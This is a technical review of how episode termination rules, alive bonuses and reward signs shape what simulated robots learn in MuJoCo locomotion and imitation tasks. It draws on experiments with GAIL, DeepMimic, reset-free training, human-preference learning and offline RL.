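According to Zhao and colleagues, an average episode length that collapses to nearly zero shows that the learner has become "suicidal", meaning that its expected return is lower if it continues than if it terminates. The quickest fix is a larger termination penalty, although the right size can change during training. For example, if a schedule gradually increases the other penalties, a reward that starts out positive may later become negative.

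Another way to avoid the problem is to support the robot early in training. Zhao and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk at different heights, with and without a "virtual harness", external forces that hold the robot upright and fade out over the first 2,000 training iterations. Across five random seeds, the robots trained with the harness got through the initial period of negative rewards faster and reached a higher final reward. The robots without it also improved eventually, so a period of negative reward doesn't necessarily trap a learner. But the harness also makes balancing easier, so it's unclear from this test how much of the benefit came from removing the incentive to fall.

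### Imitation learning

The clearest measured case comes from imitation learning, in which the learner copies an expert's demonstrations without access to the task's own reward. In Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert. The learner's reward increases with D.

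A designer can turn D into a reward in several ways. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that the common formulas have different signs:

| Reward formula | D = 0.1 (unlike the expert) | D = 0.5 (can't tell) | D = 0.9 (like the expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

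All three reward functions give more reward for behaviour that looks more like the expert's. But the first is always positive, so it acts as an alive bonus, while the second is always negative, so it rewards ending the episode early. If the episode can end early, this hidden incentive may influence behaviour more than the demonstrations do.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper by replacing the discriminator with one that always returned 0.5. With the first formula, the learner then received the same positive reward on every step and had no demonstrations to copy. It still scored around 1,000 on Hopper's usual reward, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly on the expert's actions.

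A Hopper that stands still for a full episode also scores 1,000, all from the alive bonus. The learner probably learned to stay healthy and little else, although Kostrikov and colleagues don't describe its movements. Since the reward was constant, any incentive to stay upright came from the termination rule. An imitation method that scores 1,000 on Hopper may therefore have learned nothing from the expert.

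With the second formula, the same untrained discriminator would give −0.69 per step. At γ = 0.99, standing forever would be worth −69 and falling after 50 steps about −27. Kostrikov and colleagues state that this formula makes learners collapse in tasks that require survival.

The third formula, from AIRL (Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning), can give positive or negative rewards. But early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, learners then commonly end the episode early instead of trying to imitate the expert. At D = 0.1, for example, the return is −220 for staying up and −40 for falling after 20 steps.

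A positive reward causes the opposite problem in tasks that the learner is supposed to finish. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A learner could instead go back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the first move before finishing. At γ = 0.99, this detour is worse than the expert's route only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final one. With a fully trained discriminator, the ratio is about 63%, so the detour earns a higher return. In experiments with a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks quickly, the always-positive formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

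### Giving the absorbing state a reward

These failures share a cause: the learner assumes that everything after a termination is worth zero, while the discriminator sets the rewards before it. Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator set both. When an episode terminates, their algorithm adds an explicit absorbing state to the recorded data. In this state, every number is zero except for an extra indicator, which is 1. The discriminator then learns a reward for it, as for any other state, and the return from the final step T becomes

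return = r(final step) + γ r(absorbing) + γ² r(absorbing) + …

This sum equals r(final step) + γ r(absorbing) / (1 − γ). Kostrikov and colleagues also tried using this shorter expression directly, but training was much less stable.

In Hopper, the expert presumably never falls, so only the learner's data contain absorbing states. The discriminator should learn to classify these states as the learner's and give them a low reward. With the AIRL formula, falling no longer lets the learner escape negative rewards, because they continue in the absorbing state. As the learner's healthy steps begin to resemble the expert's, they receive higher rewards, which makes falling relatively worse. In the robot-arm tasks, the expert does reach the absorbing state, so the discriminator can learn to reward finishing the task.

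The full algorithm did better than GAIL on every MuJoCo task tested within a million steps, using four demonstrations and 10 random seeds. That comparison is weak evidence about the absorbing-state reward, because the algorithm also reuses old data much more efficiently. In a separate, more relevant test, Kostrikov and colleagues used the AIRL formula with and without the learned absorbing-state reward. They conclude that the absorbing state must be handled properly to prevent early terminations.

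### Diving forward

A robot may fall even when staying up has a positive value. Duan and colleagues warn that a Hopper may get stuck "diving forward" before it learns a stable hop. A step in Hopper lasts 0.008 seconds, so each metre of progress earns a reward of 125, and even a short lunge can earn a large reward.

Suppose a beginner can do one of two things, neither of which keeps it up for long:

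- Dive: it covers 0.5 m and falls on step 40, for an undiscounted return of 62.5 + 39 = 101.5.
- Balance: it covers 0.1 m and falls on step 60, for a return of 12.5 + 59 = 71.5.

The dive earns more reward, so training reinforces it. A trained Hopper that moves at 2 metres per second for a full episode would earn 3,000, but the learner can reach that speed only through clumsy early hops that may earn less than a dive. Diving is therefore a local optimum, as running on its back is for HalfCheetah.

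Duan and colleagues did observe this behaviour in policies trained with REINFORCE, one of the simplest learning algorithms. They report that these policies tended to jump forward and fall over instead of learning a stable walk, and use this to explain the algorithm's low score on Walker. REINFORCE averaged 507 over all of training, while TRPO and TNPG, which limit how much the policy can change in one update, averaged 1,194 and 1,383. Their Walker had no alive bonus, so scoring 507 within 100 steps would have required an average speed of about 5 metres per second. The policies probably travelled some distance before they fell.

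All three algorithms had the same reward and termination rule, so these can't be the whole explanation. Duan and colleagues found that REINFORCE sometimes changed the policy greatly in a single update, even with a small learning rate. These large changes may have made it converge on diving before exploring many alternatives.

The evidence for Hopper is weaker. *A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Kota, Mishra and colleagues, 2017) also lists diving forward as a local optimum to avoid, but doesn't report observing it. Its description of Hopper has the same misprinted angle test as the paper by Duan and colleagues, and the two papers share two authors, so the warning probably isn't independent.

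A larger alive bonus can discourage diving. In the example above, balancing becomes the better choice once the bonus exceeds 2.5 per step, because the robot that balances collects it for 20 more steps. But a larger bonus also makes standing still more attractive, which Duan and colleagues list as another local optimum. With a bonus of 1, a Hopper moving at 2 metres per second has to stay up for 334 steps to earn more than one that stands still for the full 1,000. With a bonus of 5, it has to stay up for 715 steps.

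## What happens when the bounds are removed or moved

A larger alive bonus and a stricter termination rule both encourage a robot to stay up. Ending episodes early also changes which states appear in the training data, and this may matter as much as the implicit penalty of losing future reward.

### How the ending rule filters the training data

Suppose an untrained robot always falls after 20 timesteps and can't get up again. With termination, a training budget of one million steps gives it 50,000 attempts at standing, and all of the data come from the 20 steps up to the fall. Without termination, each episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the same budget gives it only 1,000 attempts, and the robot is lying on the ground in 98% of the data.

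In *DeepMimic*, which trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) describe early termination as a way of curating the data. They argue that without it, the network uses much of its capacity to model a character struggling in vain on the ground. They compare this to class imbalance, in which a classifier trained mostly on one category learns little about the others. *MIMIC-MJX* gives a similar reason for its termination rules, which keep unrecoverable states out of the training data.

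The filter matters most early in training. Once a robot stays up for 500 steps of a 1,000-step episode, half of its data are useful even without termination, and if it never falls, the filter removes nothing. The effect should last longer for algorithms that store and reuse old steps, because the early data from the ground stay in memory for a while.

An experiment could in principle separate the filter from the implicit penalty. Ending the episode at a fall but treating the ending as a truncation would remove the penalty and keep the filter. Continuing the episode after the fall with zero reward on every step would keep only the penalty. The experiments below switch the whole rule on or off, or move its threshold, so they measure both effects together.

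The filter also leaves the learner with little practice in unusual postures. *Learning to Locomote* gives indirect evidence of this from the PyBullet versions of the tasks. It compares policies trained from the default starting poses, which vary by only 0.1 radians per joint, with policies trained from a wider range, and tests both on the wider range. A width of 30% means each joint could start anywhere within 30% of its limits.

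| Body | Width of starting poses in the test | Score after training on the same width | Score after training on the default poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1,358 | 761 |
| Walker2D | 30% | 2,359 | 644 |
| Ant | 100% | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 2,002 | 2,118 |

The three bodies whose episodes end at a fall lost between 44% and 73% of their score when they had trained only on the default poses. HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early, lost nothing, perhaps because it had already been in many odd postures during training. But HalfCheetah is also a stable body that settles into similar positions from many starting poses, so the lack of a termination rule may not be the reason.

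### Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid without an ending rule

In the most direct test on the standard bodies, Sun and colleagues trained Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid with and without termination. They used TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG), a more stable successor to DDPG, and their own extension of TD3, which adds the learned summary of recent steps described earlier. Both algorithms learned to move in all three tasks with termination, but neither succeeded in any of them without it.

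They also removed the alive bonus from the training reward. Otherwise, every full episode without termination would have collected the same bonus (1,000 for Hopper and Walker2d, 5,000 for Humanoid), and returns with and without termination would not have been comparable. The learners without termination were therefore rewarded for speed minus motor effort, as in HalfCheetah, and this reward gave them no information about posture.

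Turning off `terminate_when_unhealthy` in current versions is a milder change, because a fallen robot can get up and earn its alive bonus again. Learners might therefore do better than they did in this experiment.

Algorithms can learn HalfCheetah even though it also has no posture information, probably mainly because of its body. The cheetah stands on a front leg and a back leg, so it is harder to tip over, and it can still earn reward by wiggling forward on its back. A Hopper balances on one foot and falls almost at once. Without termination, nearly all of its early data come from the ground, where it can probably earn very little reward.

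The experiment does not show whether the learners would have succeeded with more training. If termination only speeds up learning, a long enough run without it should reach the same gait, but a learner stuck in a local optimum might never reach it. Both cases would look like failure under a fixed training budget.

*Learning to Locomote* kept the termination rule and varied the alive bonus instead. It trained TD3 policies on PyBullet's Walker2D with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, using ten runs for each value, and scored all the policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked far better than the other two. With no bonus, the robot tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without taking a step.

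Termination alone was not enough for this Walker2D to learn to walk, although the Walker2d of Sun and colleagues and the Walker in the benchmark of Duan and colleagues both learned without a bonus. The difference may come from PyBullet's reward, which also subtracts points for collisions and for joints close to their limits. Without a bonus, a walker early in training could easily have a negative reward per step, and it would then get a higher total reward by falling.

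### When the reward already describes the posture

*DeepMimic* shows what happens when the reward describes the whole movement. A simulated humanoid had to copy a short recording of a person, and at every step its reward depended on how closely it matched the recording:

- rotation of the joints: 65% of the reward
- position of the hands and feet: 15%
- speed of the joints: 10%
- position of the centre of mass: 10%

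Normally, an episode ended when certain body parts, such as the torso or head, touched the ground. In the comparison runs, every episode lasted the full 20 seconds. Peng and colleagues turned off the early-ending rule when they scored all the final policies, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible return.

| Skill | Trained with termination | Trained without termination |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |
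| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.358 |

For the three acrobatic skills, the score fell by more than half. Peng and colleagues describe a local optimum in which the character falls over and mimes the movement while lying on the ground. The character still earns reward there because the two joint terms make up 75% of the total, and it can match many of the joint angles and speeds while on its back. Ending the episode would remove this steady partial reward, as it would for back-running in HalfCheetah.

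Walking hardly changed. The detailed reward evidently compensated for the missing termination rule, whereas the speed-only reward of Sun and colleagues did not. This suggests that a termination rule matters more when the reward contains less information about posture.

The comparison is loose because the two experiments differ in other ways. *DeepMimic* used PPO instead of TD3, and its policy set target joint angles instead of torques. It also started each episode at a random point in the recording, so training covered every phase of a good stride even if the character fell soon afterwards. Most of the scores come from a single training run, though Peng and colleagues report consistent behaviour across repeated runs.

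### One hundred bodies and three fall thresholds

Qiu and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which they moved the threshold as well as removing it. They used 100 simulated robots with 5 to 15 motors each. An earlier project had evolved these bodies by repeatedly altering them and keeping the ones that performed well. The bodies belong to three families:

- 41 "Floor" bodies, evolved to move fast on flat ground
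- 37 "variable terrain" bodies, evolved to cross slopes, steps and rough ground
- 22 "manipulation" bodies, evolved to push a box across such terrain

Every body had to learn the same task from scratch, moving forward on flat ground. The reward was forward speed minus a small control cost, without an alive bonus, so the threshold changed no step's reward. It only determined when an episode ended. Qiu and colleagues compared three rules:

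- end the episode when the torso drops below 20% of its starting height
- end it when the torso drops below 50%
- never end it because of a fall (reset-free training)

The 50% rule is the closest to the lower limits of Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. All episodes also had a limit of 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. Three random seeds for each combination of body and rule gave 900 controllers, and PPO trained each for 5 million steps.

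To compare the controllers fairly, Qiu and colleagues tested all of them with the same 20% fall threshold for ending episodes. They scored each controller by its average reward per step, which is close to the robot's speed in metres per second. They repeated the main comparisons without a fall threshold in the test.

#### The ranking of the bodies

Changing the threshold changed which bodies ranked highest. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two rules put the bodies in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

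| Training rules compared | Observed correlation | Expected from seed noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% threshold and no threshold | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 20% threshold and 50% threshold | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 50% threshold and no threshold | 0.21 | 0.89 |

The last column is needed because two sets of runs under the same rule don't produce identical rankings either. If W is the average correlation between rankings from single seeds under one rule, the reliability of a ranking based on three seeds is

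3W / (1 + 2W)

This gives 0.93 for reset-free training and 0.85 for the 50% threshold. If the two rules differed only by seed noise, their rankings should correlate at √(0.93 × 0.85), or about 0.89. The observed correlation was 0.21.

A control experiment supports this result. For 60 of the bodies, the torso never fell to the 10% threshold, so training with that threshold amounted to training without one. For these bodies, the rankings from the 10% threshold and from reset-free training correlated at 0.92, while the rankings from the 50% threshold and from reset-free training correlated at only 0.44.

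The termination rule could therefore lead someone to choose the wrong robot design. When trained with the 50% threshold, the five best bodies under the 20% threshold earned 49% as much reward as the five best under the 50% threshold. Ranking each body by its worst score across the three rules was safer. In the data used to choose them, the top bodies in this ranking earned at least 91% as much reward under each rule as that rule's own best bodies.

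#### How much the bodies lost

Reset-free training lowered the average score in every family, but by very different amounts. Each loss in the table is the average of the individual bodies' percentage losses relative to training with the 20% threshold.

| Family | 20% threshold | 50% threshold | No threshold | Loss without threshold | Same loss, scored without a fall threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
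| Floor | 2.43 | 1.84 | 1.45 | 45% | 36% |
| Variable terrain | 2.30 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 16% | 5% |
| Manipulation | 2.65 | 2.32 | 2.09 | 28% | 15% |

The last column is the fairer measure of movement, because the usual test stopped robots that had learned to move with their torsos low. Floor controllers from reset-free training dropped below the 20% threshold in 61% of their test episodes. When the test let them continue, they covered an average of 31.2 m in 20 seconds, compared with 44.5 m for floor controllers trained with the 20% threshold.

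This result is much milder than the complete failure Sun and colleagues saw, probably partly because of the robots' bodies. Many of these robots are low and have several limbs, so they may still be able to push themselves along after a fall. Across all 100 bodies, taller ones tended to keep less of their reward without a threshold (a correlation of −0.53), and those with more limbs attached directly to the torso tended to keep more (0.50). Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid are tall, and Hopper has only one limb.

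But part of the correlation with height follows from the 20% threshold itself. The 28 shortest bodies described earlier could reach it only if their torsos sank into the floor, so the two rules were practically the same for them, and they kept 98% of their reward on average. The other 72 bodies lost more: 56% for Floor, 24% for variable terrain and 40% for manipulation.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the Floor bodies lost the most because evolution on flat ground selected them for speed on a predictable surface, while rough terrain exposed the others to more stumbles and awkward positions. The controllers all started from scratch, so any advantage must lie in the bodies. The results fit this explanation but don't test it separately.

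#### Thresholds that end the episode too soon

The 50% threshold had the opposite problem for some bodies. Each robot starts slightly above the floor and drops onto it. With their motors off, 45 of the 100 bodies were below the threshold one second later. Most controllers learned to stop the fall in time, but episodes for 11 bodies averaged at most 20 steps (0.4 seconds).

Ten of the 11 were variable-terrain bodies, and they account for most of that family's poor score under the 50% threshold. Without them, the family's average rises from 1.47 to 2.01. The learner trained on these bodies for the same 5 million steps as on the others, but most of those steps probably came from the first half-second of an episode.

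These failures don't explain the main results. Without the 11 bodies, the rankings from the 50% threshold and from reset-free training still correlated at only 0.25, and Floor bodies still lost more than variable-terrain bodies in reset-free training. But most of the apparent harm from raising the threshold to 50% came from such runs. Leaving out all 23 bodies with at least one such run reduces the loss to between 4% and 8% in each family.

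#### A second algorithm and a second kind of rule

Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment with SAC on 24 of the bodies, chosen to cover a wide range of outcomes, so the averages don't represent the whole set. Floor bodies again gained the most from the 50% threshold compared with reset-free training. They averaged 4.34 with the 50% threshold, 3.92 with the 20% threshold and 2.80 without a threshold. The five manipulation bodies scored about 4 under all three rules.

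The stricter Floor rule can't make a faster gait possible, because any gait that stays above the 50% threshold is also allowed under the other two rules. The higher score must therefore come from which gaits the learner found. With only six Floor bodies, the gap between 4.34 and 3.92 may be partly noise, but the gap between 4.34 and 2.80 is large.

In another test, an episode ended when the torso touched the ground, whatever its height. How strongly a body responded to this rule correlated only weakly (0.19) with how strongly it responded to the height threshold, so the losses by family can't be carried over to tilt or contact rules.

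### Variations on Humanoid and Ant

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the same effect in Humanoid. They generated three groups of 30 Humanoid bodies with different dimensions and trained them with PPO under four rules: no height limit, Gymnasium's own height range, and thresholds at 20% and 50% of the starting height. This took 1,800 training runs. They ran all the tests without a fall rule.

The rankings with and without a rule correlated at 0.58 to 0.73 in two of the groups, but at only 0.11 to 0.19 in the third. Rankings from different seeds under the same rule also differed, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.69. After correction for the number of comparisons, no effect of the rule could be distinguished from this variation between seeds.

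Humanoid's height limit may still have an effect despite this result. The experiment compared the order of the bodies, and a rule that helped all of them equally would leave that order unchanged. The result also doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, who measured whether one standard Humanoid could learn at all.

For Ant, removing the lower height limit should change nothing, since the torso can't get low enough to reach it. An Ant that flips over and can't right itself lies there until the 1,000-step time limit ends the episode, and the next episode starts with the Ant on its feet.

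Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023), in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, removed those restarts as well. They trained Swimmer and Ant in one continuous run, using an algorithm that rewards the robot for visiting varied states. Across ten seeds, Swimmer learned about as well and as consistently as it did with regular restarts. Ant's results varied more between seeds, which Berrueta and colleagues attribute to Ant's ability to flip upside down, a state they treat as irreversible.

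Their algorithm still did better on Ant than two alternatives, including SAC, so some learning is possible without restarts. The contrast with Swimmer fits the filter explanation, since Swimmer can't fall and so doesn't need a filter. But Ant also has eight motors to Swimmer's two, and that alone could make Ant's results less consistent.

### Are the standard bounds loose or tight?

Sun and colleagues call a bound loose if the best gait would respect it anyway, and tight otherwise. A loose bound can still help the learner find that gait. For example, if HalfCheetah's fastest gait is upright, a limit on tilt would be loose, but it could still keep weaker learners from getting stuck on their backs.

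The large experiment gives some evidence that height limits usually don't exclude a body's fastest gait. Without a threshold, the learners could have used any gait that the 20% threshold allowed, plus all the lower ones. If many bodies had a faster gait close to the ground, reset-free training should have produced higher speeds. Instead, average speeds were lower in all three families, even when the test had no fall threshold. But the learners may have missed faster low gaits, and some individual bodies may be faster with a low gait despite the lower averages.

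Whether a bound is loose also depends on how one removes it. With `terminate_when_unhealthy` off, a robot loses its alive bonus on every unhealthy step. Ignoring differences in motor effort and contact costs, a gait that breaks the bounds then has to be faster than the best healthy gait by more than

share of unhealthy steps × alive bonus / velocity weight

With termination turned off, a gait that is always outside the bounds must be faster than one inside them to make up for the lost healthy bonus. The difference is 1 metre per second for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and 5 / 1.25 = 4 metres per second for Humanoid. If a user widens the healthy ranges instead, the robot keeps its bonus in every posture, so the original bound is tight if any gait outside it is faster than the best gait inside it.

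**Ant.** The lower limit never acts, so it neither helps nor harms. The upper limit of 1.0 m is probably loose, because it could constrain only a gait with very high leaps. To reach it, an Ant would have to take off at 2.2 metres per second, which would keep it in the air for about 0.45 seconds. At a forward speed of 5 metres per second, it would cover more than 2 m in that time, which seems ample for a robot that stands 75 cm tall.

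**Humanoid.** The hip-gliding gait that Dharna and colleagues describe shows that a humanoid can move while below a minimum height. To score higher than the best upright run under the default reward, it would have to be more than 4 metres per second faster, which is very unlikely for a robot that pushes itself along with its hips. The height limit therefore almost certainly doesn't exclude any floor gait that would outscore running. It still made a large difference to learning in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, where TD3 succeeded only with termination.

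**Walker2d.** The torso may lean by up to 57 degrees, so an ordinary run fits easily within the bounds. They mainly exclude crawling, sliding and somersaults. A gait that broke the bounds on every step would have to be 1 metre per second faster than the best run to score as well. The bounds are probably loose, but the evidence that they help is stronger, because TD3 failed without them, as it did on Humanoid.

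Of the standard bounds, Hopper's 11.5-degree limit on torso angle is the most likely to constrain the gait. While a robot is in the air, its total angular momentum stays constant, so swinging the leg forward tips the torso the other way. A longer or quicker stride needs a bigger swing, and the limit restricts how far the torso can tip in response. Walker2d can avoid much of this tipping by swinging its two legs in opposite directions, which Hopper can't do with only one leg.

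The speed advantage needed is also small. A hop that tipped the torso past the limit for a fifth of each stride would lose an average of 0.2 per step in alive bonus, so it would need to be more than 0.2 metres per second faster to earn more reward overall. With termination on, the same hop would end the episode in its first stride, and the learner would be unlikely to discover its advantage.

TD3's failure without termination is little evidence about whether the bounds exclude faster gaits, because a learner that can't hop at all won't find a faster hop outside the bounds either. A better test would start with a trained Hopper and widen the angle limit by a degree or two at a time while training continued. The robot could already hop, so it would no longer need early termination to learn how. If it got faster and its torso began to swing past 11.5 degrees, the original bound was excluding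 a faster gait.

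## What the ending rule tells a learner that the reward does not

A learner can learn to stay upright from the ending rule alone, even if its reward contains no information about the task. That helps anyone who wants a robot to walk, but it is a problem for researchers testing whether a method can learn a task on its own, for example from human feedback or curiosity. They may credit the method with upright walking that came from the environment's ending rule.

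### Learning from a constant reward

Suppose a Hopper gets a reward of 1 on every step, whatever it does. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return is about 18 if it falls after 20 steps, 87 if it falls after 200 and 100 if it never falls. The learner can therefore still raise its return by staying healthy for longer. The value of a state is a discounted count of the healthy steps still to come, so it is low for a Hopper that is about to tip over and high for one that is well balanced. The learner is never given the height and angle limits of 0.7 m and 0.2 radians, but after thousands of falls it can estimate roughly where they are.

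HalfCheetah would learn nothing from the same reward, because every policy would have a value of 100.

The Hopper that Kostrikov and colleagues trained with a constant reward scored about 1,000 in this way, and a constant negative reward would have taught it to fall. A constant reward also works in some video games. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout, where a longer game means more points.

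### Learning from human preferences

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach simulated robots without giving them the task's reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the clip in which better things happened. A neural network learned a reward that predicted these choices, and the policy trained on that reward.

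Christiano and colleagues removed the ending rule from the robot tasks they used to test learning from human comparisons. If falls had ended the episode, the policy could have learned to stay up before the raters taught it anything. They call this a "subtle source of supervision" that could confound their results. They replaced the rule with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the learner had to discover that penalty. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as a learner given the true reward.

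Information about posture now had to come from the raters. For Hopper and Walker, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use the centre's height only as a tiebreaker. For Ant, they were told to judge first by whether the robot stood upright, and to use speed as the tiebreaker. On Ant, human feedback clearly beat automatic feedback based on the true reward, although the human result came from a single run. Christiano and colleagues credit the instruction about standing upright, and note that the true reward had a similar but less useful bonus. If that was the standard alive bonus, an Ant lying on its back would have received it too, which would explain why the bonus helped less than the instruction.

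Fixed-length episodes also solve a problem that Christiano and colleagues don't mention as a reason for using them. Their model gives the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 as

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the learned rewards over each clip. Adding the same constant to every step's reward multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor if the clips are equally long, so the probability doesn't change. The comparisons therefore can't determine this constant, which could decide whether falling pays in a task that ends at a fall but makes no difference in a fixed-length one.

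With the rule removed, Christiano and colleagues also trained Hopper to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The standard rule would have ended each attempt once the torso tipped past 11.5 degrees.

The "seals" environments, a suite built for testing methods that learn rewards, also have fixed-length versions of the MuJoCo tasks.

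Fixed-length episodes can make the task harder, as they did for Sun and colleagues' learners. If a preference-learning method fails on a fixed-length Hopper, the learned reward may be fine and the policy may have failed to optimise it. Training a second policy on the true reward in the same fixed-length task would help show whether the learned reward or the optimisation caused the failure.

### Learning from curiosity

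Burda and colleagues trained policies with no task reward. The only reward was a second network's error in predicting what would happen next, so the policy received more reward in situations that network had not yet learned to predict. They tested this in 54 environments, most of them Atari games.

A squared prediction error is never negative, so when used as a reward with an ordinary end-of-episode signal, it would also act as an alive bonus. The learner could then score highly by avoiding death rather than by exploring. Burda and colleagues therefore hid the signal. The learner estimated future reward beyond the end of each episode, as it would after a truncation, so it treated death like any other transition.

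The agents still avoided dying. Each death restarted the game, and the agents had seen its opening so often that they could predict it well and earned little reward there. Hiding the signal therefore removes the implicit penalty, but the restart remains. The restart can discourage dying by itself, and it still filters the training data. The robots that Christiano and colleagues trained are a stricter test because they had neither the signal nor the restart.

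One of the 54 environments was a version of Ant in which the policy saw only camera images. Burda and colleagues report that a walking-like behaviour emerged. Their evidence is a video, because they had no good score for the behaviour: the task reward measures progress along a track, and a curiosity-driven Ant may go in any direction. The result is little evidence about Hopper or Humanoid, which fall over much more easily than a four-legged body.

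### Good policies from wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took standard recordings of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and replaced the rewards with wrong ones:

- zero on every step
- a random number between 0 and 1
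- the true reward with its sign reversed

With a zero reward, standing and falling are both worth zero, so an ordinary learner would get nothing useful from it. Some offline algorithms still did very well with this reward. The table gives scores for one of them, ATAC, averaged over ten seeds, on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert. "Copying" means imitating the recorded actions directly. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, and "mixed" ones come from policies at many stages of training.

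| Recordings | Copying | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, mixed | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |

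On the medium Hopper recordings, ATAC did better when trained with any of the three wrong rewards than with the true one. Its policies also stayed up longer than the policy that made the recordings, whose episodes lasted 457 steps on average. ATAC's lasted at least 997 with any of the wrong rewards and 808 with the true one.

The learners didn't get this from a termination signal, because Li and colleagues had deleted the final step of every fall when they trained with wrong rewards. The information came from where the recordings stopped:

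1. A recording of a fall stops just before the fall, so the data contain nothing about what happens next.
2. Algorithms like ATAC are pessimistic, which means that they assume a bad outcome wherever the data run out.
3. The low value spreads back to the states and actions that lead there.
4. A Hopper that stays balanced keeps reaching states for which there are more data, so it avoids this loss.

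When the reward is zero, only this pessimism makes one action better than another. Li and colleagues call the result a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it is given while staying within the data. Because the health check had cut the data off at its bounds, staying within the data meant staying healthy.

HalfCheetah is a useful control because its recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information about falling. On the medium recordings, the wrong rewards gave about the same score as copying. On recordings that mixed medium and expert runs, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward but 41 to 46 with the wrong ones, below the 67.9 for copying.

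The Hopper scores also show that the ending rule doesn't teach the learner to move forward. On this scale, a score of 30.5 is a return of about 970. The Hopper that learned from random recordings and a reversed reward reached that score in episodes averaging 959 steps, so almost all of its return was the alive bonus and it was practically standing still. The one that learned from medium recordings and a reversed reward moved forward at about 2 metres per second, because its recordings showed forward hopping. On the mixed recordings, which contained more ways to stay up, wrong rewards still gave episodes of over 900 steps but clearly lower scores than the true reward.

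The effect depends on the algorithm. On the medium Walker2d recordings, another algorithm, CQL, scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1 and 15 with wrong rewards. Without the final steps of falls in the recordings, CQL scored 2.1 even with the true reward, while ATAC's score barely changed. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's value estimates became unstable without termination signals.

Li and colleagues used the true score to choose how pessimistic each algorithm should be for each combination of recordings and reward. This weakens the experiment, because the policies trained on wrong rewards benefited slightly from the right one. But there were at most four settings to choose from, so this is unlikely to explain a Hopper that stays up for 1,000 steps.

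*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found a similar pattern when it replaced every reward with zero or with the average reward. Many offline algorithms still did surprisingly well on the standard recordings, although performance dropped sharply in a maze task with random goals. The paper aimed to find tasks for testing reward learning. A task that an algorithm can solve with zero reward is a poor choice, because even a useless learned reward would appear to work.

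Li and colleagues suggest training on wrong rewards as a routine check, and turn the results into a measure of how much the data help:

best possible return / (best possible return − lowest return with a wrong reward)

If 100 is the best possible score, this gives about 12 for ATAC on the medium Hopper recordings and 1.7 on the medium HalfCheetah ones. A value near 1 means that at least one wrong reward led to almost no return.

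### Planners that have to imagine a fall

Model-based methods learn to predict how the robot will move, then use imagined trajectories to plan or to train a policy. They must detect when an imagined robot has fallen. Otherwise the trajectory continues past the fall, and the planner may choose a plan that collects reward by rolling along the ground.

*Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (2019) reports that without a termination signal, its Hopper rolled and its Ant wiggled, and that these movements could reach the same speeds as the intended gaits. The paper added height terms to the reward to restore stable gaits. This result shows that a reward for speed can fail to distinguish hopping from rolling. It doesn't show that rolling is as fast as the best hop, because the Hopper and Ant were rewarded for matching a target speed, not for going as fast as possible.

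*Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) uses both the standard tasks and versions of Hopper and Walker2d without termination. The reward in those versions is

forward velocity − 0.1 × (sum of squared motor commands) − 3 × (height − 1.3)² + 1

A torso at 0.7 m, Hopper's usual limit, loses about 1.1 reward per step, and one at 0.1 m loses about 4.3. The reward now provides the posture information that the ending rule provided before. This version also puts 100 times the standard weight on motor commands, so a difference in results between the two versions may not be due to termination.

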